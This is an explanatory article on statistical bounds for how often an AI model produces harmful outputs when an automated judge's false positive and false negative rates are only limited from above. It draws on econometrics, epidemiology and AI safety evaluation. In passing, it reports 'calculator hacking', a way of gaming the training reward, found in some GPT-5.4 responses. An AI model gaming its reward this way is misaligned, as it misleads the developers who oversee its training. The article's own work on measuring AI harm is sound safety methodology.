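# Worst-case bounds on how common harmful AI outputs are when the judge's error rates are only limited from above

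## What a flag rate says about the harm rate

The harm prevalence of an AI model, written θ, is the share of its outputs that are truly harmful, under the definition of harm chosen by the people measuring it. A widely used model produces far more outputs than people can read, so developers and researchers have an automated judge read most of them. The judge is a second AI model with instructions on what counts as harmful. It flags an output as harmful or passes it as not harmful. The flag rate, written p, is the share of all outputs that the judge flags.

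Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this at scale. They used judges built on GPT-5 Thinking to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The rates they report are flag rates, which they describe as the outputs of a measurement procedure that "may be imperfect".

The flag rate p can be far from the harm prevalence θ, because judges flag some benign outputs and pass some harmful ones. If we knew the judge's two error rates exactly, a short formula would turn p into θ. We usually don't, but we can sometimes defend an upper limit on the errors, and then we can compute an interval that contains θ. Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces bounds for mismeasured data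 back to Gini in 1921 and Frisch in 1934. For the modern treatment, she cites a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski on what one can learn about a population from data that are partly wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, extended the approach to language-model judges.

### Truth against verdict

Suppose a model has produced 100,000 outputs and the judge has flagged 2,000 of them, so that p = 2%. Suppose also, just for the moment, that an infallible reader has gone through all 100,000 and sorted them by truth as well as by verdict. The counts inside this table are invented:

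| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Benign | 800 | 97,700 | 98,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

In real life only the bottom row is visible. The right-hand column, which contains the answer (θ = 1.5%), is what everybody wants.

Call a the share of all outputs that are benign but flagged, here 0.8%, and b the share that are harmful but passed, here 0.3%. The flags that fell on harmful outputs make up p − a of the total. The rest of the harmful outputs are the ones the judge missed, which make up b. So

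θ = p − a + b.

The harm rate equals the flag rate, minus the flags on benign outputs, plus the harmful outputs that the judge passed. With the numbers in the table, this is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5.

This follows from counting alone and assumes nothing about the judge. Only the difference between a and b affects the total, so a judge with 800 false flags and 800 misses would get the prevalence exactly right even though two in every five of its flags were wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use the same fact to correct p. The average of "verdict minus truth" over all outputs equals p − θ, so estimating that average from a small human-labelled sample is enough to make the correction.

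*SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. Human annotators checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found 43 false flags and 3 misses. The judge's flag rate on those 500 responses was therefore too high by 40 in 500, or 8 percentage points, regardless of how many of the correct verdicts were flags.

### Names for the errors

There are several ways to turn the two wrong cells into a rate, and they differ only in what one divides by.

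| Measure | Divide | By | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error rate (a + b) | all wrong verdicts, 1,100 | all outputs, 100,000 | 1.1% |
| False positive rate (α) | false flags, 800 | benign outputs, 98,500 | 0.81% |
| False negative rate (β) | misses, 300 | harmful outputs, 1,500 | 20% |
| Wrong-flag share (φ) | false flags, 800 | flags, 2,000 | 40% |
| Missed-harm share (ω) | misses, 300 | passes, 98,000 | 0.31% |

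Medical statistics mostly uses the complements. Sensitivity (recall in machine learning) is 1 − β, specificity is 1 − α, positive predictive value (precision) is 1 − φ, and negative predictive value is 1 − ω. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives standard definitions of all four.

The false positive rate, α, is the share of benign outputs that the judge flags, while φ is the share of flags that are wrong. The same 800 wrongly flagged outputs make α 0.81% and φ 40%, because there are about 49 times as many benign outputs as flags. When harm is rare, a judge with a tiny false positive rate can still be wrong about a large share of what it flags.

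Even people who work with these two quantities professionally confuse them. *Corrigendum: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper by the same weather forecasters, which said "rate" (α) where it meant "ratio" (φ) and transposed the headings of the two-by-two table. *Screening Test Errors*, a manual page for the statistics package StatsDirect, uses "false positive rate" for one minus the positive predictive value, which is φ. In its worked example, a test comes out positive for 1.1% of healthy people and 95.1% of sick ones. If one person in a hundred is sick, φ for that test is about 53%, so a reader who took the manual's "false positive rate" for α would be off by a factor of almost fifty.

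*SARSteer* reports a "false negative rate" of 3/500, but this is b, because it divides the misses by all 500 responses. The false negative rate β divides the same 3 misses by the number of harmful responses, so it is larger unless all 500 were harmful.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Manski and Molinari noted that medical experts put the rate of false negatives at 0.3 or more, and that it was unclear whether the experts meant β or ω. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, thinks the technical meaning was never in doubt, and traces the figure to a study that clearly estimates β. The two readings imply very different infection rates. If a test comes back positive for 10% of people and never gives a false positive, then 14% of the people tested are infected if β is 0.3, but 37% are if ω is 0.3.

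### If the error rates are known

Flags come from two places. The judge flags a share 1 − β of the harmful outputs and a share α of the benign ones, so

p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ).

Collect the terms in θ and solve:

θ = (p − α) / (1 − α − β).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the raw frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. With the rates from the table, (0.02 − 0.0081) / (1 − 0.0081 − 0.2) gives the expected 0.015.

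The formula also implies that the raw flag rate overstates the harm rate when θ is below α/(α + β) and understates it when θ is above that value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra holds for harm. For the judge in the table, the crossover is at 3.9%. That judge misses a fifth of harmful outputs, but its flag rate still overstates the harm rate because there are so few harmful outputs to miss.

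Researchers now apply the correction to language-model judges fairly often. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under its machine-learning name, the adjusted count method. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether paired items from different reviewers of a paper are similar. On a hand-labelled set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the corrected rate is (p − 0.032)/0.840. The study applies this formula to 65,704 pairs and notes that doing so assumes the judge's error rates stay the same across all of them.

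With that judge's error rates, the running example gives a harm rate of (0.02 − 0.032)/0.840, or −1.4%, which is impossible. A judge that flags 3.2% of benign outputs and 87% of harmful ones would flag at least 3.2% of all outputs, not 2%, so at least one of the two error rates must be wrong for these outputs. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) interpret impossible results this way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* and advise analysts to discard the combinations of error rates that produce them.

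Their own example shows how much a single validation result can change the corrected rate when positives are rare. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV and 13 false negatives among 221 people with it. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. If the validation study had found no false positives, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative.

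Harm rates in deployed models are often much lower than 5%. For example, Williams and colleagues found "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.035% would produce about that many flags even if the behaviour never occurred. Correcting such a number would require knowing α to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

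One also cannot safely reuse error rates measured in another setting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy varies with the attack, the model under test and the category of harm.

If α and β are unknown, the formula is one equation with three unknowns, so the flag rate alone doesn't determine the harm prevalence. In the running example, 2,000 flags imply a prevalence of 1.9% if α = 0.5% and β = 20%. Raising α to 1.5% lowers the result to 0.6%, while keeping α at 0.5% and raising β to 90% increases it to 15.8%.

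### No limits, no information

If nothing limits the judge's errors, the harm rate θ can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In θ = p − a + b, the false flags can make up any share of the flags, from none to all, and so can the misses among the passes. For example, θ is 0 if all 2,000 flags are false and the judge missed nothing, and 100% if every flag is right and all 98,000 passes are misses.

A proof by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer shows why mild assumptions don't rule out those two extremes, implausible as they look. Imagine a judge that ignores what it reads and flags each output with a probability of 2%. If 30,000 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful, it flags about 600 of those and 1,400 of the benign ones, or 2,000 in total. If 90,000 are harmful, it flags about 1,800 and 200, so the total is still 2,000 and the flag rate is still 2%. For any harm rate θ from 0 to 1, there is a possible judge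 that would have produced exactly the observed flag rate, so the flag rate alone can't rule out any value of θ. They also prove that no number of further outputs can do so.

In symbols, this judge has α = p and β = 1 − p, so α + β = 1 and the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. The three economists say the value of their result is "the discipline it imposes on applied work, not mathematical novelty".

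Assuming that the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as benign ones, or 1 − β ≥ α, does not narrow the range of possible harm rates. The random judge flags both kinds of output equally often, so it meets this condition, and every θ from 0 to 1 is still possible. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer consider this assumption and two more elaborate orderings meant for repeated verdicts, but with a single yes-or-no verdict, all three reduce to the same inequality.

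Requiring the judge to flag harmful outputs strictly more often than benign ones doesn't meaningfully narrow the range of possible harm rates either. Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 2.001% of the harmful outputs and 1.999% of the benign ones. The flag rate is then 2%, and the judge is slightly better than chance. A similar example works for any harm rate strictly between 0 and 1.

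It helps to assume a specific margin by which the judge is better than chance. Suppose the judge flags harmful outputs at a rate at least one percentage point above the overall flag rate, and benign ones at a rate at least one point below it. In the running example, that means it flags at least 3% of harmful outputs and at most 1% of benign ones. The bounds that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive for such a margin then put θ between 1.0% and 67%. This interval is still very wide, but it excludes zero, which assuming only that the judge is better than chance cannot do. They recommend this kind of margin only as a sensitivity check unless there is independent evidence for it, because the result depends heavily on the size of the margin, which someone has to justify.

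### Sharp bounds

The identified interval is the set of all values of θ that fit both the flag rate and the stated assumptions. Its ends are sharp bounds if every value between them could be the true one, so that nobody could tighten them without more data or assumptions.

Suppose a judge reads ten outputs and flags four. A person rereads those four and finds three harmful and one benign. Nobody rereads the six that the judge passed. What share of the ten is harmful?

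The sharp bounds on the harm rate are 30% and 90%. The person has found three harmful outputs and one benign output among the ten, so the total number of harmful outputs must be between three and nine. Every total in that range is possible, because any number of the six unread outputs, from none to all, could be harmful. Bounds of 30% and 100% would be true but not sharp, because the benign output rules out ten out of ten. It would be a mistake to answer 30% to 60% without some further reason to think that most of the passes were right.

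Molinari calls a valid but too-wide answer, like 30% to 100%, an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to derive than sharp bounds and can be good enough, for instance when the only question is whether the harm rate is above some threshold. But a reader can't tell how much of the width comes from real ignorance and how much from loose reasoning, whereas the width of sharp bounds comes entirely from ignorance. The interval from 0 to 1 for a judge with no limits on its errors is sharp, since the random judge could produce the same flag rate at any harm rate.

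Narrowing the interval therefore requires more data or stronger assumptions. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski (2003) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. Assuming exact values for α and β gives a single value for θ, but few people could defend those values to the decimal place that rare harms require. An upper limit, such as the claim that the judge gets no more than one verdict in a hundred wrong, is much easier to defend.

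## A limit on the judge's total error

The easiest limit to state is one on the total error rate, a + b ≤ λ. If the judge gets at most one verdict in a hundred wrong, λ = 1%.

The bounds come straight out of θ = p − a + b. For a given flag rate, θ is highest when there are no false flags and the misses take up the whole limit, which gives p + λ. It is lowest when there are no misses and every error is a false flag, which gives p − λ. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so

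max(0, p − λ) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, p + λ).

In the running example, with p = 2% and λ = 1%, the harm rate is between 1% and 3%, or 1,000 to 3,000 of the 100,000 outputs. Collecting more outputs doesn't shorten this interval, because its width is 2λ (or less, if it is cut off at 0 or 1).

The judge in the earlier table made 1,100 errors, slightly more than a 1% limit allows. The interval still contains the true 1.5% because the false flags and misses partly cancel. The bounds need only |a − b| ≤ λ. But a − b equals p − θ, so assuming this directly would mean assuming how close p is to θ, which is what the bounds are meant to establish. A limit on a + b is a claim about the judge, which people can debate without knowing θ.

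### Two judges that reach the bounds

To show that the bounds are sharp, we need a possible judge for every harm rate between them. The two ends are the easiest. Here are two judges that each read 100,000 outputs, flag 2,000 and get exactly 1,000 wrong:

| | Harmful, flagged | Benign, flagged | Harmful, passed | Benign, passed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only false positives | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 98,000 | 1% |
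| Makes only false negatives | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 97,000 | 3% |

Anyone who sees only the 2,000 flags and knows only that λ = 1% cannot tell which of these judges produced them.

For a harm rate between 1% and 2%, take a judge with fewer false flags and still no misses. With 400 false flags, for example, θ is 1.6%. For a harm rate between 2% and 3%, take a judge with no false flags and fewer than 1,000 misses. In general, if θ is at or below p, set a = p − θ and b = 0, and if θ is above p, set a = 0 and b = θ − p. The total error is then |θ − p|, which is within the limit for every θ in the interval. The construction never needs more false flags than there are flags, because θ is at least 0, or more misses than there are passes, because θ is at most 1. So every value in the interval could be the true one. (If we knew that the errors ran in only one direction, half of the interval would drop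 out.)

The same construction is useful to people who can't agree on λ. If the harm rate is θ and the flag rate is p, the judge must be wrong on at least |θ − p| of all outputs. Someone who sees a flag rate of 2% and believes the harm rate is 5% must therefore believe that the judge is wrong on at least 3% of outputs.

### Holding the data fixed

In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), Horowitz and Manski derived these bounds for any population share measured with error. They published the paper in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*.

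Horowitz and Manski were responding to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad records can't change much. Statisticians in that field work out how far errors could push an estimate from a fixed truth, whereas Horowitz and Manski take the observed data as fixed and work out which truths could have produced them.

The difference matters because the data rule some errors out. If λ = 1% and the judge hasn't run yet, its flag rate might turn out to be a full percentage point above the harm rate. Once the judge has flagged 0.1% of outputs, the flag rate can be at most 0.1 points too high, because only those flags can be false. This is why max(0, p − λ) stops at zero when λ is larger than p.

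The average of a quantity with no natural maximum, such as income, is a standard example of an estimate that is not robust, because a single absurd record can move it by any amount. Horowitz and Manski show that once the data have been collected, the true average still has finite bounds, provided that whether a record is wrong does not depend on its true value.

They also answer the objection that a researcher who reports a plain estimate doesn't have to commit to any λ. Without some limit on the errors, they reply, nobody can say how far off the estimate might be. They argue that robust methods depend on an implicit limit anyway, since it makes no sense to guard against "small" contamination without an idea of how much there is. They quote a standard textbook in which Hampel and colleagues put gross errors in routine data at 1 to 10%.

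Choosing a single correction instead of computing bounds can be unreliable, because the estimate can depend heavily on the correction chosen. *Partial Identification of Poverty Measures with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Chavez-Martin del Campo, 2006) cites a study that used several methods to adjust Latin American income data for misreporting. Mexico's estimated poverty rate was 14% under one method and 76.6% under another, a difference of 57 million people.

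### Corrupted and contaminated data

In Horowitz and Manski's setup, each record shows either the true value or a value from another source, and nobody can see which. At most a share λ of the records come from the other source. Horowitz and Manski work out two versions of this setup.

In the *corrupted sampling* model, the bad records can be any records, so the errors might all fall on harmful outputs or all on benign ones. This model gives the bounds above, from p − λ to p + λ. A bad record can still be right by luck, so a limit on bad records isn't quite a limit on wrong verdicts. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, limits the share of wrong labels directly and gets the same interval.

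In the *contaminated sampling* model, errors strike independently of the truth. Imagine a software fault that replaces 1% of the judge's verdicts with arbitrary ones, hitting harmful and benign outputs equally often. The other 99% of verdicts are correct, and because the fault picks its victims blindly, the outputs they belong to have the same harm rate as the whole. If r is the share of flags among the replaced verdicts, then

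p = (1 − λ)θ + λr.

Nobody knows r, but it lies between 0 and 1. Solving for θ at those two extremes gives

(p − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ θ ≤ p/(1 − λ),

again cut off at 0 and 1. Equal limits on the false positive rate and the false negative rate lead to the same formula.

For p = 2% and λ = 1%, the contaminated model gives a range of 1.01% to 2.02%. The lower end is almost the same as under the corrupted model, but the upper end falls from 3% to just above the flag rate. Under the corrupted model, all 1,000 errors in 100,000 outputs could be missed harmful outputs. Under the contaminated model, faults affect 1% of outputs regardless of whether they are harmful, so they would affect only about 20 of roughly 2,020 harmful outputs.

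That one extra assumption yields a large gain, but it is wrong for most judge errors. It might hold for timeouts or garbled replies, but a judge mostly errs because of what an output contains. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder for a judge to detect than explicit violence. If so, the errors cluster on certain harmful outputs, and the contaminated bounds can exclude the true rate of harmful outputs.

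Horowitz and Manski apply their bounds to US household incomes in 1989. The census bureau had failed to interview 4.5% of the households in its survey, and 8% of the people in the remaining households hadn't given full answers. So at most 12.1% of households had missing information, which the bureau filled in with imputed values. In the published figures, which combined real and imputed incomes, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. With λ = 12.1%, the corrupted model bounds this share between 39.4% and 63.6%, and the contaminated model bounds it between 44.8% and 58.6%.

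Horowitz and Manski could get λ here from the bureau's count of missing answers. But their bounds apply to the incomes households would have *reported* if all had answered, and they explicitly leave aside the possibility that people misstate their incomes. For a judge, the corresponding count would cover lost or unreadable verdicts but not misjudgements, which are usually the main worry.

### When the bounds break down

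In robust statistics, the breakdown point is the largest share of bad data an estimate can tolerate before errors could push it to the edge of its possible range. Horowitz and Manski apply the idea to bounds. For a share such as θ, the breakdown point is the smaller of p and 1 − p in both the corrupted and the contaminated model.

With a flag rate of 2%, breakdown occurs at λ = 2%. At that value and above, the lower bound is zero, so the data no longer show that the model produced any harmful outputs. The upper bound is only 4% at breakdown and doesn't reach 100% until λ = 98%. For rare harms, the data can therefore still show that harm is uncommon when λ is well above the breakdown value.

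A simple share is fragile in this respect. Chavez-Martin del Campo compared the share of people in poverty with a broad class of measures that also account for how poor those people are, and none of those measures has a lower breakdown point than the share.

### Rare harm

This table shows how the bounds change with λ at two flag rates:

| Limit on total error (λ) | Bounds when p = 2% | Bounds when p = 0.1% |
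|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.95% to 2.05% | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% to 2.1% | 0 to 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% to 3% | 0 to 1.1% |
| 5% | 0 to 7% | 0 to 5.1% |

If a judge is right on at least 99% of outputs and flags 0.1% of them, the harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.1%, which is eleven times the flag rate.

When harm is rare, a judge can satisfy a limit on total error and still miss most or all harmful outputs. At the upper bound of 1.1%, 1,100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful and the judge has caught 100 of them, so its false negative rate is 91%. A judge that passes every output would also satisfy λ = 1%, as long as no more than 1% of outputs were harmful.

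A developer's judge may well have a much lower false negative rate β than that, but a limit on total error doesn't include this information. Harmful outputs are such a small share of all outputs that the judge can miss nearly all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. To use what the developer knows about β, we need to limit β separately.

The total-error limit is more useful when harm is common. If a red team is attacking a model and the judge flags half of the responses, λ = 5% puts the harm rate between 45% and 55%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

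### Why accuracy on a test set is not λ

Setting λ to the judge's overall error rate on a labelled test set can produce an interval that does not contain the true rate of harmful outputs, even if α and β are the same in deployment as they were on the test set.

Take a judge with α = 10% and β = 2%. On a test set that is half harmful, it wrongly flags 5% of all items and misses 1%, for a total error rate of 6%. Now use it on traffic in which 1% of outputs are harmful:

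| | Half-harmful test set | Traffic with 1% harm |
|---|---|---|
| False flags (a) | 5% | 9.9% |
| Misses (b) | 1% | 0.02% |
| Total error rate | 6% | 9.9% |
| Flag rate (p) | 54% | 10.9% |

The judge flags 10.9% of the traffic. With λ = 6%, the bounds are 4.9% to 16.9%, and the true harm rate of 1% is far outside them.

If λ is too small, the interval becomes narrower and looks more impressive, with no sign that anything is wrong. The total-error interval always contains the flag rate p, because a perfect judge is compatible with any λ, so every flag rate is consistent with the limit. When we put wrong error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula earlier, we got a negative answer and knew that something was off.

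The total error rate depends on the mix of outputs:

a + b = α(1 − θ) + βθ = α + (β − α)θ.

When harm is rare, nearly all outputs are benign, so the total error rate is close to α. It moves linearly towards β as harm becomes more common. Test sets usually need many harmful examples to be useful, so they tend to have a much larger share of harmful outputs than real traffic. Total error on such a test set is therefore too low to serve as λ when α is above β, as in the example, and higher than necessary when β is above α.

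Published error rates show how large the shift can be. Chen and colleagues give rates for three older models that classified 1,000 responses as toxic or not, of which 65% were toxic. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, reports average rates for several small open models, including two with very lopsided errors. The last two columns here follow from the formula, assuming that α and β stay the same:

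| Judge | α | β | Total error, 65% harmful | Total error, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 20.5% | 18% | 13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.1% | 33.8% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude-2 | 13.7% | 65.5% | 47% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 39% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 35% | 84% |

On the harm-rich mix, Llama-3.1-8B makes fewer errors than OLMo-2-7B, but on the 1% mix it misjudges five outputs in six because it flags nearly everything. Claude-2 gets almost half of the harm-rich mix wrong, yet at 1% harm its error rate is level with those of the two GPT-4 models. It still misses two thirds of the toxic responses, but these are now so rare that missing them adds little to its total error.

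*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and benign items because it gives the two groups equal weight. This average is sensible for comparing judges, but it doesn't give λ either. One minus the balanced accuracy is (α + β)/2, which is the total error rate on a half-harmful test set. For the judge with α = 10% and β = 2%, that is again a misleading 6%.

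One safe choice for λ is the larger of α and β, because the total error rate is a weighted average of the two and can't exceed the larger at any harm rate. For that judge, λ = 10% gives bounds of 0.9% to 20.9%, which contain the true 1% but are very wide. Anyone who can set λ this way knows something about each error rate and would do better to use both.

Using a total error rate measured elsewhere sometimes works. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano, 2011) bounds poverty rates in ten European countries. Its limit on total error comes from a single study, which compared Norwegians' survey answers with administrative records and implied that the survey put 6.5% of people on the wrong side of the poverty line. The paper adds two standard errors to get λ = 7.3% and uses that limit for every country. In Denmark, where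 10.1% of respondents were poor according to their survey answers, the limit alone puts the true rate among respondents between 2.8% and 17.4%.

The main risk in taking λ from Norway was that Italians and Greeks might misreport their incomes more often than Norwegians do. Differences in poverty rates were not a threat to the 7.3% limit. The Norwegian survey misclassified 5.2% of people who weren't poor and 9.4% of people who were, and its total error was 6.5%, which implies that about 30% of the sample was poor by the line used. Estimates for the ten countries were lower, at 11% to 21%. If the error rates for each group were the same as in Norway, the total error in those countries should be around 6%, because fewer people were in the group that is misclassified more often.

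Users of AI judges also assume that error rates measured in testing will hold in use, and there is evidence against it. *Safety-Flag* found that both kinds of error depend on the benchmark. Even its more balanced moderators wrongly flagged more on a test built from harmless requests that look dangerous than on a set of chat messages. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy varies with the attack partly because attacks can make a model produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses the judge was trained on. In those cases α and β themselves change, so reweighting the test results to match the harm rate of the traffic won't produce a valid λ.

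## Separate limits on false positives and false negatives

The total error rate changes with the mix of harmful and benign outputs. The false positive rate α and the false negative rate β stay the same when only the mix changes, so it makes sense to limit each directly, with α ≤ ᾱ and β ≤ β̄. For example, with ᾱ = 1% and β̄ = 20%, the judge flags at most one benign output in a hundred and misses at most one harmful output in five.

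The bounds follow from the equation for the flag rate:

p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ).

The first term is the flags on harmful outputs and the second is the flags on benign ones. For the upper end, note that the second term can't be negative and that the first is at least (1 − β̄)θ. So p ≥ (1 − β̄)θ, which gives

θ ≤ p/(1 − β̄).

For the lower end, the first term is at most θ, because the judge can't flag more harmful outputs than there are. The second is at most ᾱ(1 − θ). So p ≤ θ + ᾱ(1 − θ) = ᾱ + (1 − ᾱ)θ. Subtracting ᾱ and dividing by 1 − ᾱ gives

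θ ≥ (p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ).

Cutting both off at 0 and 1, we get

max(0, (p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, p/(1 − β̄)).

In the running example, where the judge flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs, the harm rate is between 1.01% and 2.5%. At the lower end, 1,010 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags all of them and wrongly flags 990 of the 98,990 benign outputs. At the upper end, 2,500 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 2,000 of them and no benign outputs.

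### One limit for each end

The false positive limit ᾱ appears only in the lower bound, and the false negative limit β̄ only in the upper bound. A developer who wants to show that harm is rare therefore needs to justify a limit on false negatives. Lowering ᾱ from 1% to 0.1% would raise the lower bound to 1.9% but leave the upper bound at 2.5%.

This is because the worst case for the upper end is a judge with no false positives, which any ᾱ allows. Actual false positives still raise the upper end because they are included in p. In the table at the start, the judge missed 20% of harmful outputs, so dividing its 1,200 correct flags by 0.8 gives the true total of 1,500. Dividing the 800 false flags by 0.8 adds another 1,000, which brings the upper bound to 2,500.

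A judge that flags nearly everything is the extreme case. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a judge with the error rates quoted earlier for Llama-3.1-8B (α = 85%, β = 8%) would flag about 85% of all outputs, and β̄ = 8% would give an upper bound of 92% on the harmful share.

For the earlier judge that flagged 10.9% of traffic, the safe choice of λ = 10% gave bounds of 0.9% to 20.9%. Separate limits of ᾱ = 10% and β̄ = 2% also tighten these bounds, to 0.98% and 11.1%.

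### Why the bounds are sharp

As before, we need a possible judge for every harm rate in the interval.

If θ is at or below p, a judge that flags every harmful output and has a false positive rate of (p − θ)/(1 − θ) will have a flag rate of p. Its false positive rate is within the limit ᾱ exactly when θ is at least (p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ).

If θ is above p, a judge with no false positives and a false negative rate of 1 − p/θ flags a share p of all outputs. That false negative rate is at most β̄ exactly when θ is at most p/(1 − β̄). So every value between the bounds could be the true share of harmful outputs.

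Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this with a method that also works for graded scores. They fix the harm rate θ and calculate the largest share of outputs that could be both harmful and flagged. For yes-or-no verdicts, that is the smaller of θ and p. The harm rate is possible if this maximum meets two conditions. It must be at least (1 − β̄)θ, or the judge would miss too many harmful outputs, and at least p − ᾱ(1 − θ), or the judge would flag too many benign ones. Solving both conditions for θ gives the same interval.

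Each bound is also sharp when only the error limit it depends on is known. Someone who knows nothing about the judge's false negatives can still use the lower bound, but the upper bound is then 100%.

### Rare harm again

With a limit on the false negative rate, the upper bound on the share of harmful outputs is a fixed multiple of the flag rate. A limit on total error instead makes the bound a fixed amount higher than the flag rate, even when the flag rate is very small.

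| Limit on false negatives (β̄) | Upper end as a multiple of p | Upper end when p = 2% | Upper end when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 0.125% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 95% | 20 | 40% | 2% |

With λ = 1%, the corresponding upper ends are 3% and 1.1%. At p = 0.1%, assuming that the judge catches at least half of all harmful outputs lowers the upper end from 1.1% to 0.2%. Getting 0.2% from a limit on total error would require assuming that the judge is right on at least 99.9% of outputs.

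The false negative limit gives a lower upper bound than the overall error limit when β̄ is below λ/(p + λ). For λ = 1%, that threshold is 33% at a flag rate of 2% and 91% at a flag rate of 0.1%. So when flags are rare, even a very high limit on the judge's false negative rate can be more useful than a low limit on its overall error rate.

OpenAI's judge flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, so a false-negative limit of β̄ = 50% would cap the true rate at 70.4 per 100,000. The cap rises steeply as β̄ approaches 100%, doubling between 90% and 95%.

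The lower end doesn't improve in the same way. It is zero whenever ᾱ is at least p, so at a flag rate of 0.1%, the judge's false positive rate must be known to be below 0.1% before the data can show that any harm occurred. With ᾱ = λ, the lower end is (p − λ)/(1 − λ) rather than p − λ, a negligible gain when λ is small.

### Molinari's matrix of error rates

These bounds are an instance of what Molinari called the direct misclassification approach in her 2008 paper. One writes all the judge's verdict rates as a matrix, treats its entries as unknown, and adds whatever one knows about them as restrictions. For a yes-or-no judge the matrix is:

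| | Harmful outputs | Benign outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 1 − β | α |
| Judge passes | β | 1 − α |

Each column of the matrix adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by the true shares, θ and 1 − θ, gives the observed shares, p and 1 − p. A harm rate θ is in the identified interval if at least one matrix that meets the restrictions maps it to the observed flag rate p.

The approach also works with more than two categories. Molinari applied it to types of pension plan in a survey of older Americans, and one could use a larger matrix for a judge that sorts outputs into several kinds of harm.

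The matrix doesn't require a separate source of bad records, as Horowitz and Manski's setup does. Nicoletti and colleagues consider this its main advantage. Their poverty figures could be wrong because of misreported incomes, a wrong adjustment for household size or a badly estimated poverty line, and the matrix covers all three without modeling any of them. A judge's error rates likewise cover errors from misreadings, vague instructions and garbled replies.

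Molinari's results can be restated for a single number λ that limits either the total error or each error rate. Limiting each error rate is the stronger assumption and gives the narrower interval, which has the same formula as the interval under contaminated sampling.

Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, apply both kinds of limit to a 1990 survey of older American men. The survey asked a broad question about needing help with daily activities, then asked more specific questions only of men who answered yes. Of all the men surveyed, 7.3% reported needing help with bathing or showering. With λ = 25%, limiting the total error puts the true share between 0 and 32.3%, while limiting each error rate separately puts it between 0 and 9.7%.

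Manski and Molinari consider whether it would be worth asking everybody the specific question. They suppose that this would reduce λ to 15% and leave the reported share unchanged. The upper end would then fall by 10 percentage points under the total-error limit, but by only about one point under the limit on each rate. The value of better data therefore depends heavily on which kind of limit one believes.

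The narrower interval is harder to justify here. Manski and Molinari took rough guidance from two reliability studies, which implied total error rates of at most 36% and 17%. If a quarter of all answers could be wrong and few men need help, the men who do need it might deny it far more than a quarter of the time. If 32.3% of men needed help, which is the upper end, 77% of them would have denied it. A judge's overall accuracy is likewise easy to mistake for evidence about its false negative rate.

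### Two rates, two limits

Using one limit for both error rates is simple but can waste information. Nicoletti and colleagues set a common limit of 11.3%, about two standard errors above the 9.4% false negative rate in the Norwegian study, where the false positive rate was only 5.2%.

In Denmark, 10.1% of respondents were poor by their own answers. The common limit of 11.3% is higher than that, so the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 11.4%. If we instead add two standard errors to each error rate separately, the limit on false positives, ᾱ, is 6.2%, and the bounds become 4.2% to 11.4%. We can now conclude that there is some poverty in Denmark, using the same validation study and the same margin for error.

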